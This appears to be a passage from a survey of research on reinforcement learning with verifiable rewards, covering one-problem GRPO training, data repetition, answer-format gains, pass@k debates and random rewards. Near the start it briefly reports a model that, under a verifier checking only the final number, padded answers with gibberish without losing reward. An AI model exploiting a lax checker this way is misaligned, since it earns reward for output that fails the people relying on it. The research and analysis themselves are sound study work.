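This is puzzling because a group of eight correct answers carries no signal. The explanation lies partly in an extra term in the training objective, which rewards entropy. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

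$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. The objective in these runs includes a bonus of 0.001 times the average entropy, which keeps the answers varied, so the model still makes occasional mistakes. A single mistake in a group of eight answers gets an advantage of −2.65. If the model is right 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups contain a mistake, or about five of the 128 groups in each step, which is enough to keep training going.

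Wang and colleagues conjecture that the objective's entropy term pushes the model to try other ways of reasoning, and the policy gradient then penalises those that lead to a wrong answer on the sail problem. They haven't proved this, but without the entropy term the model improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling more randomly during training added another 0.8.

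The model eventually overfit. By step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages. The verifier compares only the final number, so the gibberish did not reduce the reward. On test questions, the model still wrote readable solutions and scored 74.0% on MATH500.

### Changing the reference answer

The team then changed the reference answer and removed parts of the objective, always training on the sail problem. The scores are the best each run reached on each benchmark.

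| Training | Reference answer | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Full objective | 12.8 (original) | 74.8% | 17.5% |
| Full objective | 12.7 (correct) | 73.4% | 17.9% |
| Full objective | 4 | 57.0% | 9.2% |
| Full objective | 929725 | 64.4% | 9.6% |
| Policy gradient only | 12.8 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Everything except the policy gradient | Not used | 65.4% | 7.1% |
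| Entropy term only | Not used | 63.4% | 8.8% |

Correcting 12.8 to 12.7 made no clear difference. The two wrong answers did more harm, but the absurd one, 929725, did less than the plausible one, 4. The model never answers 929725, so every group gets the same reward and the policy gradient is zero. That run was therefore nearly the same as training without rewards, and it scored about the same. The base model does sometimes answer 4, so GRPO reinforced that answer and the model learned to give it consistently.

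Training with the entropy term alone raised the MATH500 score by 27 points within 20 steps. With further training, the outputs became random and accuracy fell to zero. The entropy term uses no information about which answers are correct, and the team suspects that the early gain comes mostly from fixing the format of the model's answers. Rewarding correct answers added about 9 points on MATH500 beyond what the other terms achieved, and about 10 on AIME, where the other terms hardly helped.

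### Models that gain less

Training a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the sail problem alone raised its average across six benchmarks from 22.4% to 40.2%. Training on four selected problems gave 42.5%, and training on all 1,209 gave 42.8%. Sixteen randomly chosen problems did no better than the sail problem alone.

Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 17.5% to 19.0% when trained on the sail problem alone. Training on 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%, so the small gain seems to reflect the model more than the number of problems.

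The full set had a clearer advantage on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1. On AMC 2023, a set of American competition problems, the score rose from 60.9% to 71.6% with one problem and to 80.6% with 1,209. On OlympiadBench, a harder set, it rose from 30.2% to 39.3% with one problem and to 46.5% with 1,209. One problem provided a little over half of the full set's gain on each benchmark. A likely reason is that this model had already learned from demonstrations much of what a single problem brings out in a base model, so further progress depended more on practice with varied problems.

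### From 8,000 problems to 16

LIMR, a method for choosing training problems published in early 2025, made a smaller cut, from about 8,000 mathematics problems to 1,389. As Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, LIMR trains a preliminary model on the whole set and records the reward on each problem over time. It then keeps the problems whose rewards rise most closely in line with the average. In their runs on Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model, training on the LIMR subset gave 38.0% on mathematics, compared with 37.2% for the full MATH training set. Like the search for the sail problem, this selection needs a training run on all the data first.

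Li and colleagues also trained on single "polymath" problems, which they hoped would improve reasoning in many subjects. At each of 140 steps, they sampled 16 answers to each of 128 copies of the problem, for a total of about 287,000 rollouts. Training on the best of the existing mathematics problems they report matched training on the LIMR subset in mathematics, at 38.0%, and averaged 29.2% across all subjects, compared with 25.0% for LIMR. Training on a geometry problem lowered the mathematics score from 20.4% to 15.5%, so a badly chosen problem can make a model worse.

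The gains outside mathematics are weaker evidence than they look. The untrained model scored 5.1% on biology and 0.0% on one group of science questions. Many of these questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would do better, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Adding one solved problem to the prompt, without any training, raised the average across subjects from 6.4% to as much as 19.4%.

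The team reports even better results from training on a problem that language models wrote for the purpose, combining biology, chemistry and physics. It asks how many photons of violet light are needed to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. Breaking the 30 bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole, at 20 each, and two photons supply only about 598.5, so the answer should be 3. The team had accepted 2 as the reference answer because several strong models agreed on it. Training helped even though this answer was slightly wrong, as it did with 12.8 for the sail problem.

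Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement*, varied the number of problems more systematically. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and averaged six mathematics benchmarks:

| Distinct problems | 8 | 16 | 128 | 256 | 1,209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 44.0% | 48.4% | 48.9% | 48.9% | 49.6% |

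They describe the drop in scores below 16 training problems as a critical threshold, which is too strong. About two-thirds of the drop comes from AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 questions, and the MATH score was 69.8% with either 8 or 16 problems. Their theoretical argument doesn't establish a threshold either, because it bounds the number of updates, not the number of distinct problems. It also assumes that each update follows, on average, the gradient for the whole range of problems, which isn't true when training repeats the same 16.

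A second experiment is more informative because it fixes the total number of rollouts:

| Total rollouts | One problem | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 27.8% |
| 10,000 | 40.7% | 35.2% |
| 30,000 | 41.5% | 41.8% |
| 250,000 | 43.6% | 49.6% |

Training on a single problem works better when rollouts are scarce, but the advantage is gone by 30,000 rollouts. The single-problem runs had no entropy term, which probably explains why they levelled off so early.

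### Repeating problems or adding new ones

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested repetition directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics and kept the total amount of training data fixed:

$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

Here $D_{\text{unique}}$ is the number of distinct problems and $\tau$ is how many times the model trains on each one. With a total of 50,000 problems, counting repeats, $\tau = 25$ means 2,000 distinct problems and $\tau = 100$ means 500. Each subset had the same mix of difficulty as the full set. Accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed up to 25 repetitions, but at 100 the models clearly overfitted.

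A limit of about 100 useful repetitions per problem fits the run on 1,209 problems better than the run on one. The 1,209-problem run passed 100 repetitions at about step 945, and its test scores stopped improving significantly at about step 1,000. The single-problem run went far past 100 repetitions and kept improving, perhaps because of the entropy term. It also started from a model that needed little new knowledge.

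*Scaling Behaviors* also gives a formula for how much more data helps. If $L$ is the share of held-out problems that the model gets wrong and $N$ is its number of parameters, then

$$\log L = -k(N) \log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $K_{\max}$, $N_0$ and $E(N)$ are fitted to the results. With the fitted values for base models, doubling the data reduces the number of mistakes by 3% to 4% for a 7-billion-parameter model and by about 8% for a 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller model therefore has to see many times more data before the difference shows on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

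Repetition can also make a model's solutions less varied, which ordinary accuracy does not measure. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed Qwen2.5-Math-7B through 20 passes over the MATH training set. After the fifth pass, success on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH500 stayed at about 72%. On two harder benchmarks, the later passes added little to pass@1 and considerably lowered pass@k for large $k$. The model kept shifting probability toward solutions that were already likely and lost others that would have solved some of the harder problems.

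Reusing data can also help in supervised fine-tuning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for the same amount of computation, several passes over a smaller set of long demonstrations can work better than one pass over a larger set.

### A million environments

The largest developers train on far more than a few thousand problems. In December 2026, Lambert described reinforcement learning across about a million environments, with the biggest runs using more than 10,000 GPUs for weeks at a time. An environment is a task together with what the model needs to carry it out, such as files and tools, and a way to score the result. Lambert also compares how much computing time different models spent on pretraining and on reinforcement learning:

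| Model | Pretraining, GPU-hours | Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam, October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | over 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small, November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 |

Measuring the shift in GPU-hours exaggerates it somewhat, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time on sampling, which uses the hardware less fully, but the direction is clear. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computation fell from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of post-training, including reinforcement learning, rose from 5% to 55%.

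These developers may still benefit from using many prompts, because training on a single problem serves a different purpose from training on a million environments. The sail problem mostly brought out skills that the model already had. The best evidence is an experiment without training, in which Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution into the prompt as an example. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then averaged 37.4% on the six benchmarks, up from 22.4%. GRPO on the same problem reached 40.2%, so the example alone produced about 84% of the gain. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the example produced about 45% of the gain, so GRPO added considerably more.

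Training on a single problem may not teach the model a skill it lacks. Answering a question about a sail doesn't require the model to find a bug in a large program or recover from a failed web search, so GRPO has no attempts at those tasks to reinforce. Even large amounts of mathematics may not help with other subjects. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, training on mathematics barely changed scores on programming and science, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who wants all of these abilities needs prompts for each. In *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a survey of more than 150 studies and reports, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that small sets can be enough when the base model already supports the skill, while larger sets matter for rare cases and for covering several domains.

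Large runs also repeat their prompts much less. Beam, a model from Reflection AI, generated more than 100 million rollouts. Lambert does not give the number of environments, but if there were a million, each would have about 100 rollouts, or six groups of 16. That is well within the 25 repetitions that did no harm in mathematics. The same 100 million rollouts on 1,209 problems would mean more than 5,000 groups per problem.

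Even a small set of useful problems may have to come from a large pool, because the most useful ones can change as the model improves. Zhu and colleagues chose a new 10% of the prompts for each stage of training. They favoured prompts whose gradients pointed in the same direction as those of a validation set, which suggests that training on these prompts will also help with the validation problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 2.66 times fewer steps than with the full dataset.

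Long training runs also run out of useful prompts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), a model trained on 12,000 prompts eventually solved about three-quarters of them on every attempt, which left only about 3,000 useful ones. To replace them, the study combines solved problems into harder ones. A set of 12,000 prompts can form up to 144 million ordered pairs.

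## Re-scoring trained models: what GRPO adds

Part of the gain from the sail problem came from fixing the format of the model's answers. The apparent size of such a gain depends on the program that scores the benchmark. To measure how much, Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated answers from released models trained with verifiable rewards and from their base models, then scored the same answers with more than one program.

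### One set of answers, two extractors

Most benchmark scores rely on an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in a model's text and compares it with the answer key. One question in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, asks for a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ends its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model puts the letter B in a LaTeX box, the format mathematics verifiers usually check. Both answers are correct, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks the base model's answer wrong.

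On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the box-only extractor reported that training had raised accuracy by 30.6 points. Lyu then scored the same outputs with an extractor that accepts any explicitly stated answer, boxed or not, and the gain shrank to 9.8 points. Lyu calls the difference the format gain:

$$30.6 - 9.8 = 20.8 \text{ points}, \qquad \frac{20.8}{30.6} \approx 68\%$$

Lyu repeated this on ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. All the trained models had learned from mathematics, so the benchmarks tested subjects outside their training. The average gain was 22.5 points when measured with extractors copied from public code, but 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. Pooled over all the comparisons, 82% of the gain measured with the copied extractors came from answer format. The figure was still 79% when the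 prompt asked for a boxed answer, and 77% when language models read the answers in place of Lyu's extractor.

Even 9.8 points is probably an overestimate. With the Qwen team's extractor, which also accepts letters in the text, the gain on the same ARC-Challenge outputs was only 1.0 point, partly because it picked up base-model answers that Lyu's extractor missed. With another extractor, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", the score fell by 1.8 points.

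The result did not hold for a larger model. On Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version, the format share was 2.1%, with a confidence interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the base model already gave one nearly every time, so training could improve its formatting very little. One pair of models is not enough to tell whether the size, the training recipe or the base model made the difference.

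Lyu's 82% does not apply to mathematics benchmarks. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the outputs with a readable answer had a box, both before and after training, and the format gain for box-only extractors was close to zero. The 82% also can't be subtracted from published scores, because the developers of most of these models used another prompt, random sampling and a script built on the Qwen team's code, and Lyu did not reproduce their evaluation. But the problem could easily occur elsewhere, because at least 13 of the 17 published results of this kind that Lyu surveyed came from answers extracted from text.

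### A reward for format alone

Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of format by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the sail problem again, this time with a reward of 1 for any final answer the verifier could parse, right or wrong.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 6.7% | 17.6% |
| Any readable answer | 65.4% | 8.8% | 29.2% |
| Correct answer | 72.8% | 15.4% | 35.0% |

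The format reward produced about 80% of the gain on MATH500 but only about a quarter of the gain on the much harder AIME. Training with the format reward on 1,209 problems instead of one made almost no difference, with an average of 28.7%. That makes sense, since a reward that ignores correctness depends little on the content of the problems.

"Format" covers two different faults here, which is why these results seem to clash with Lyu's near-zero format gain in mathematics. In Lyu's multiple-choice tests, the base models gave answers in the wrong place. Wang and colleagues checked for this by having a language model judge whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the output. The base model scored 35.8% by this method and 36.0% with the ordinary extractor, so it put hardly any correct answers outside the box. The small base model had a worse problem with repetition, which ended about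 40% of its MATH500 responses and can keep it from reaching an answer at all. Learning to finish its responses makes the model more useful, even if it involves no new mathematics.

The choice of problem matters more when the reward depends on correctness. Rewarding correct answers beat rewarding format by about six points on average with the full sail problem, but by only about one point with the cube root alone.

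### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same distinction in a model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, each of which tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a paragraph break. Feature numbers don't match across separately trained autoencoders, so the team trained a single one on activations from both Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and its GRPO checkpoints, which means that feature 4,974, for example, has the same meaning before and after GRPO training.

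Over 600 steps, about ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest near the model's output. The strengthened features responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the boundaries between steps. Features for units and for the things a problem was about weakened.

The team also graded the answers in two ways. The strict score counted only correct answers in the format that training had rewarded, and the lenient score counted correct answers in any format.

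| Model | Strict | Lenient | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After 600 steps of GRPO | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Base model with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

GRPO more than tripled the strict score, while the lenient score rose by 3.3 points. The confidence intervals are consistent with a test of 120 questions, so that rise amounts to four questions. For the last row, the team added the strengthened features to the base model's activations as it generated text, without any training, and this alone reproduced the effect of GRPO.

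Longer training did help. Progress had stalled because the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, had shrunk to almost nothing. After another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the lenient score reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model in that test. The test had only about 120 questions, so the result is only suggestive.

Format alone doesn't explain all of the evidence either. When the team removed a small set of arithmetic features from the trained model, its lenient GSM8K score fell from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing format features changed it by less than a point. So the trained model relies on calculation, but boosting the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points that training had added in that comparison.

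*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes the model's final output distribution but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

Prompting provides a baseline that takes less compute than training. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, the model scored 45.2% with worked examples and 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

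### The sharpening dispute

Researchers use the term "sharpening" for training that only makes a model more likely to give answers it already gives. If GRPO only sharpens, the base model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Pass@k measures how often a model solves a problem within k attempts.

Shao and colleagues raised this possibility in the DeepSeekMath paper. They compared pass@k with majority-vote accuracy, the share of problems on which the most common of $k$ answers is correct. On both GSM8K and MATH, reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy but not pass@k. They concluded that it had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not improved its fundamental abilities. They thought their data might be one reason, because every question came from the earlier SFT stage and they used an ordinary sampling method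 to generate answers.

In 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues made this a general challenge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Trained models scored higher than their base models when $k$ was small, but lower when $k$ was large. They concluded that current training with verifiable rewards does not produce fundamentally new reasoning. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, PPO, GRPO and several other algorithms fell short of the base model's pass@256. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add new reasoning patterns.

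Du and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale. They picked 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly when it always chose the most likely token, but correctly after reinforcement learning. With random sampling, the base model solved 78% of them within eight attempts and all 29 within 64. GRPO can reinforce a correct answer only if one appears in the sampled group, so it is not surprising that it mostly fixes problems the base model could already solve some of the time.

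Pass@k has a weakness at large $k$, however, because it counts lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and even blind guessing would hit the right one in 256 attempts about 23% of the time:

$$1 - 0.999^{256} \approx 0.23$$

The replies to Yue and colleagues mostly point to cases where the trained model stays ahead. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) repeated the pass@k experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* and reported that training can extend what a model can solve. Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that this happens when training lasts long enough, and that the effect is largest where the starting model is weak.

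*AuXSpec* (2026) has one of the clearest examples. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what a program should do, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. Within 256 attempts, the final model solved 96.3% of the test problems and the SFT model solved 85.7%. The final model did better with eight attempts than the SFT model did with 256. It solved 33 problems that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved. The gap was still narrowing between 128 and 256 attempts, so the SFT model might solve some of those 33 with more attempts, but a solution that appears once in several hundred attempts is of little use in practice.

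A model can also improve in ways that pass@k misses. In *Steepest Paths First* (2026), 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on 250 hard MATH problems but changed pass@256 by only 0.4 points. The same training made the model much better at recovering from an error the researchers planted in its working. It recovered without any announcement of a correction in 40% to 46% of cases, up from 8%.

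*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reconcile the two camps. It finds that models keep relying on the base model's features, so they improve mostly on easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend what they solve, but they lose the ability to solve some easy ones. In a heavily trained subject, those losses can keep the new successes from showing up in pass@k.

### Which errors disappear

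Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, split a model's errors according to what it would take to remove them. The first kind disappears when the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Majority voting over 16 answers removes the second. In the third, a correct answer is among the 16 but loses the vote, and in the fourth none of the 16 is correct. Together they add up to the whole single-attempt error rate. Fan measured them on MATH-500 before and after 150 steps of GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct:

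| Errors, as a share of all answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by a lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Removed by majority voting | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Correct answer present but outvoted | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| No correct answer in 16 attempts | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Total | 61.2% | 48.6% |

Only the first two rows improved, and a user could have gotten that improvement without training. The majority vote fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, whereas in DeepSeekMath it rose.

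Fan blames the training objective. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $a^*$ the correct answer. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = q(a^*) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The expression in brackets is the Brier score, a standard way to score forecasts that is highest on average when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. The last sum is the chance that two attempts agree, whether or not they are right. Maximising pass@1 therefore partly rewards agreement.

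On a single problem this does no harm, because both parts are highest when the model always gives the correct answer. They conflict when the model can't tell problems apart. Suppose 70% of a group of similar-looking problems have the answer A, and the other 30% have an extra condition that makes it B. A model that always answers A gets 70% on the first attempt and 70% within 16 attempts. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gets $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ on the first attempt, but 99.9% within 16. Training for pass@1 favours the first model, and once the model stops answering B, GRPO has no correct answers to the B problems from which to learn the extra condition.

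The argument is more convincing than the measurements. The rise in outvoted answers, from 15.6% to 16.8%, amounts to about six of 500 questions. Pass@16 stayed at 83.6% on that set, but fell from 56.7% to 53.7% on a harder set of competition problems. Fan proposes an objective that drops the agreement term for most of training, but has tested it only in simulations.

### Which decisions change

If GRPO only sharpened the base model's distribution, sharpening that distribution directly should work just as well. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a sampler that raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which makes likely answers much more dominant. On MATH-500, the sampler recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, depending on the model. On AIME, it brought no consistent improvement, although it also worked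 less well on long answers, and more of them ended without a result.

A much smaller intervention worked far better. The team ran Qwen3-4B-Base and its GRPO-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. They used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose from the base model's 10.0% to 18.4%. The trained model alone scored 19.3%, so the substituted tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

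The trained model starts its answers with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35% of the gain. The later choices contributed more but are hard to imitate. Making the base model write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%, and three-quarters of the borrowed tokens in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording.

Each borrowed token also changes everything the base model writes after it. The mixed answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost twice the base model's length, so 4% of the tokens is not 4% of the influence. With more attempts, the mixture overtook the trained model:

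| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The first two rows repeat Yue and colleagues' result, in which the trained model's lead is gone by 256 attempts. The third row suggests that the trained model's choices are more useful than its own pass@256 implies, because the base model solves more problems with them when its answers stay varied. It is less certain that the mixture beats the base model at 256 attempts, because the confidence interval for that difference just includes zero. The experiment also doesn't prove that the trained model found solutions the base model could never write.

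### What this means for the choice of data

A developer who mainly needs answers in a usable format can get most of the benefit by training on almost any prompts, but should probably try worked examples in the prompt first. If GRPO brings out a skill the model already has, a few well-chosen problems may be enough, as the sail problem was, but the base model then limits how much training can improve results. In Fan's run, the share of questions with no correct answer in 16 attempts did not change after training. Fan expects such problems to require a stronger model's solutions or an outside search.

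That limit can move for problems in the training set. With ordinary GRPO, Zhu and Han's model learned to solve some of the problems it had failed 64 times. This kind of progress requires many hard problems that the model solves occasionally, and enough training to learn from them.

A developer can find out in advance which situation applies by sampling the base model, say, 64 times on each of a few hundred problems and scoring the answers with an extractor that accepts any format. If the 64 answers to a problem usually include a correct one but the first is rarely correct, GRPO has plenty to reinforce. If they almost never include a correct one, more prompts of the same kind are unlikely to help much, and the money is better spent on demonstrations, hints or a stronger base model.

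## Random, wrong and self-voted rewards

If GRPO mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not have to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards, one of which was assigned by coin toss. (Rulin Shao, the first author, is not the Shao of DeepSeekMath.) The coin-toss reward raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers.

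### Five rewards

Every run used GRPO with 16 rollouts per question, no KL penalty and no entropy term. The untrained model scored 49.4%.

| Reward | What earns 1 point | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | Matching a wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | +21.4 |
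| Format | Putting anything in an answer box | +13.8 |

For the majority-vote reward, the original model answered each question 64 times before training, and its most common answer served as the reference answer for the whole run. For the incorrect reward, the team kept only the questions whose majority answer was wrong and rewarded that wrong answer. They suggest that this helps because many wrong answers are close to the right one, so much of the reasoning behind them is sound. The model also has to finish with a readable answer to earn the reward.

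On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points, and the format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

The team repeated the experiment on eight more models. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one. OLMo2, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. On Meta's Llama models, the format, incorrect and random rewards mostly had no effect or made performance worse.

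### How a coin toss can change a model

Suppose a coin toss decides each rollout's reward, and four of eight rollouts win. GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever they contain. Each rollout is equally likely to get +1 or −1, so without clipping the average update is zero.

Clipping changes this when the software makes several updates per round of sampling. These runs made eight. After the first update, the ratio $w$ between a token's current and old probability can leave the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Clipping then removes the positive advantages above the range and the negative ones below it, so the average push on the token is

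$$\begin{cases} +\mu\, \nabla_\theta w & \text{if } w < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le w \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\, \nabla_\theta w & \text{if } w > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of a positive advantage times its average size, here 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Clipping therefore pushes a token back towards the range it has left.

Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 85% never gets the downward push, because it would have to reach 102% to cross the upper limit. It does get the upward push if it falls below 68%. A token at 2% gets the downward push as soon as it passes 2.4%. Shao and colleagues argue that, over many steps, this concentrates probability on whatever the model already tends to write. In their runs, the average probability of the sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly level without it.

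Randomly rewarding one rollout in a thousand eventually worked about as well as rewarding half of them, although at that rate only about 1.6% of groups of 16 contain any reward, or roughly one group per step.

It is less certain that clipping explains the whole gain. With clipping switched off, random rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy, though some runs still reached high accuracy by chance. The team also tried making one update per round, which keeps every ratio at 1. Those runs were steadier and didn't improve, but they made only an eighth as many updates. Gupta and Joshi cite a rival analysis, according to which the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. That fits the idea that training makes the model favor what it already tends to do, but it doesn't explain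 why this would improve accuracy.

### A habit worth strengthening

Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an unusual and useful tendency to write Python code when answering math problems, although it can't run the code. It does this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, and its accuracy is 60.9% when it writes code and 28.0% when it doesn't. For example, when asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it writes a short program, makes up the output, 10.816653826391969, and correctly answers $3\sqrt{13}$.

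Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions on which the model switched from prose to code. Prompting had a similar effect without any training. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. Clipping can strengthen habits in any model, but this improves the score only if the habits are useful.

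Code doesn't fully explain the gains either. The format reward stopped helping when the team withheld it from answers containing Python, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 under the same restriction. The model could improve in other easy ways, such as by not repeating itself, which also accounted for part of the gain from the sail problem. The model is so sensitive to its prompt that even meaningless filler text could raise its starting score considerably.

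### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer a less flattering explanation. They gave models the beginning of each test problem and let them continue. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 problem word for word ("it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?") and answered it correctly. This table shows how often models reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%:

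| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only the first 60% of each question. This is hard to explain unless its training text contained the problems, and probably their solutions.

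To test whether memory produced the gain from random rewards, the team wrote a program that generates new arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have seen. The answers have many decimals and models almost never get them exactly right, so the correct reward was a score between 0 and 1 for how close the model's answer was. Training with this reward steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems and largely no gains on 10-step problems, while reversed rewards quickly ruined the model.

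This test has a weakness, because long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in more than novelty. Writing code that never runs may help a model organise a word problem but do little to help it divide 94 by 6, so the code explanation also predicts little gain here. AIME 2025 has the same weakness, because it is much harder than MATH-500 as well as newer. A better test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500.

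Some evidence also points against pure recall. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change, which it couldn't do by repeating memorised answers. But when they reworded the story around a problem, the model stopped writing code, so familiarity does matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training questions do not overlap with Qwen's training data, but Qwen may still have seen the test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens. Final accuracy depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string. So even when there is no problem to remember, the prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

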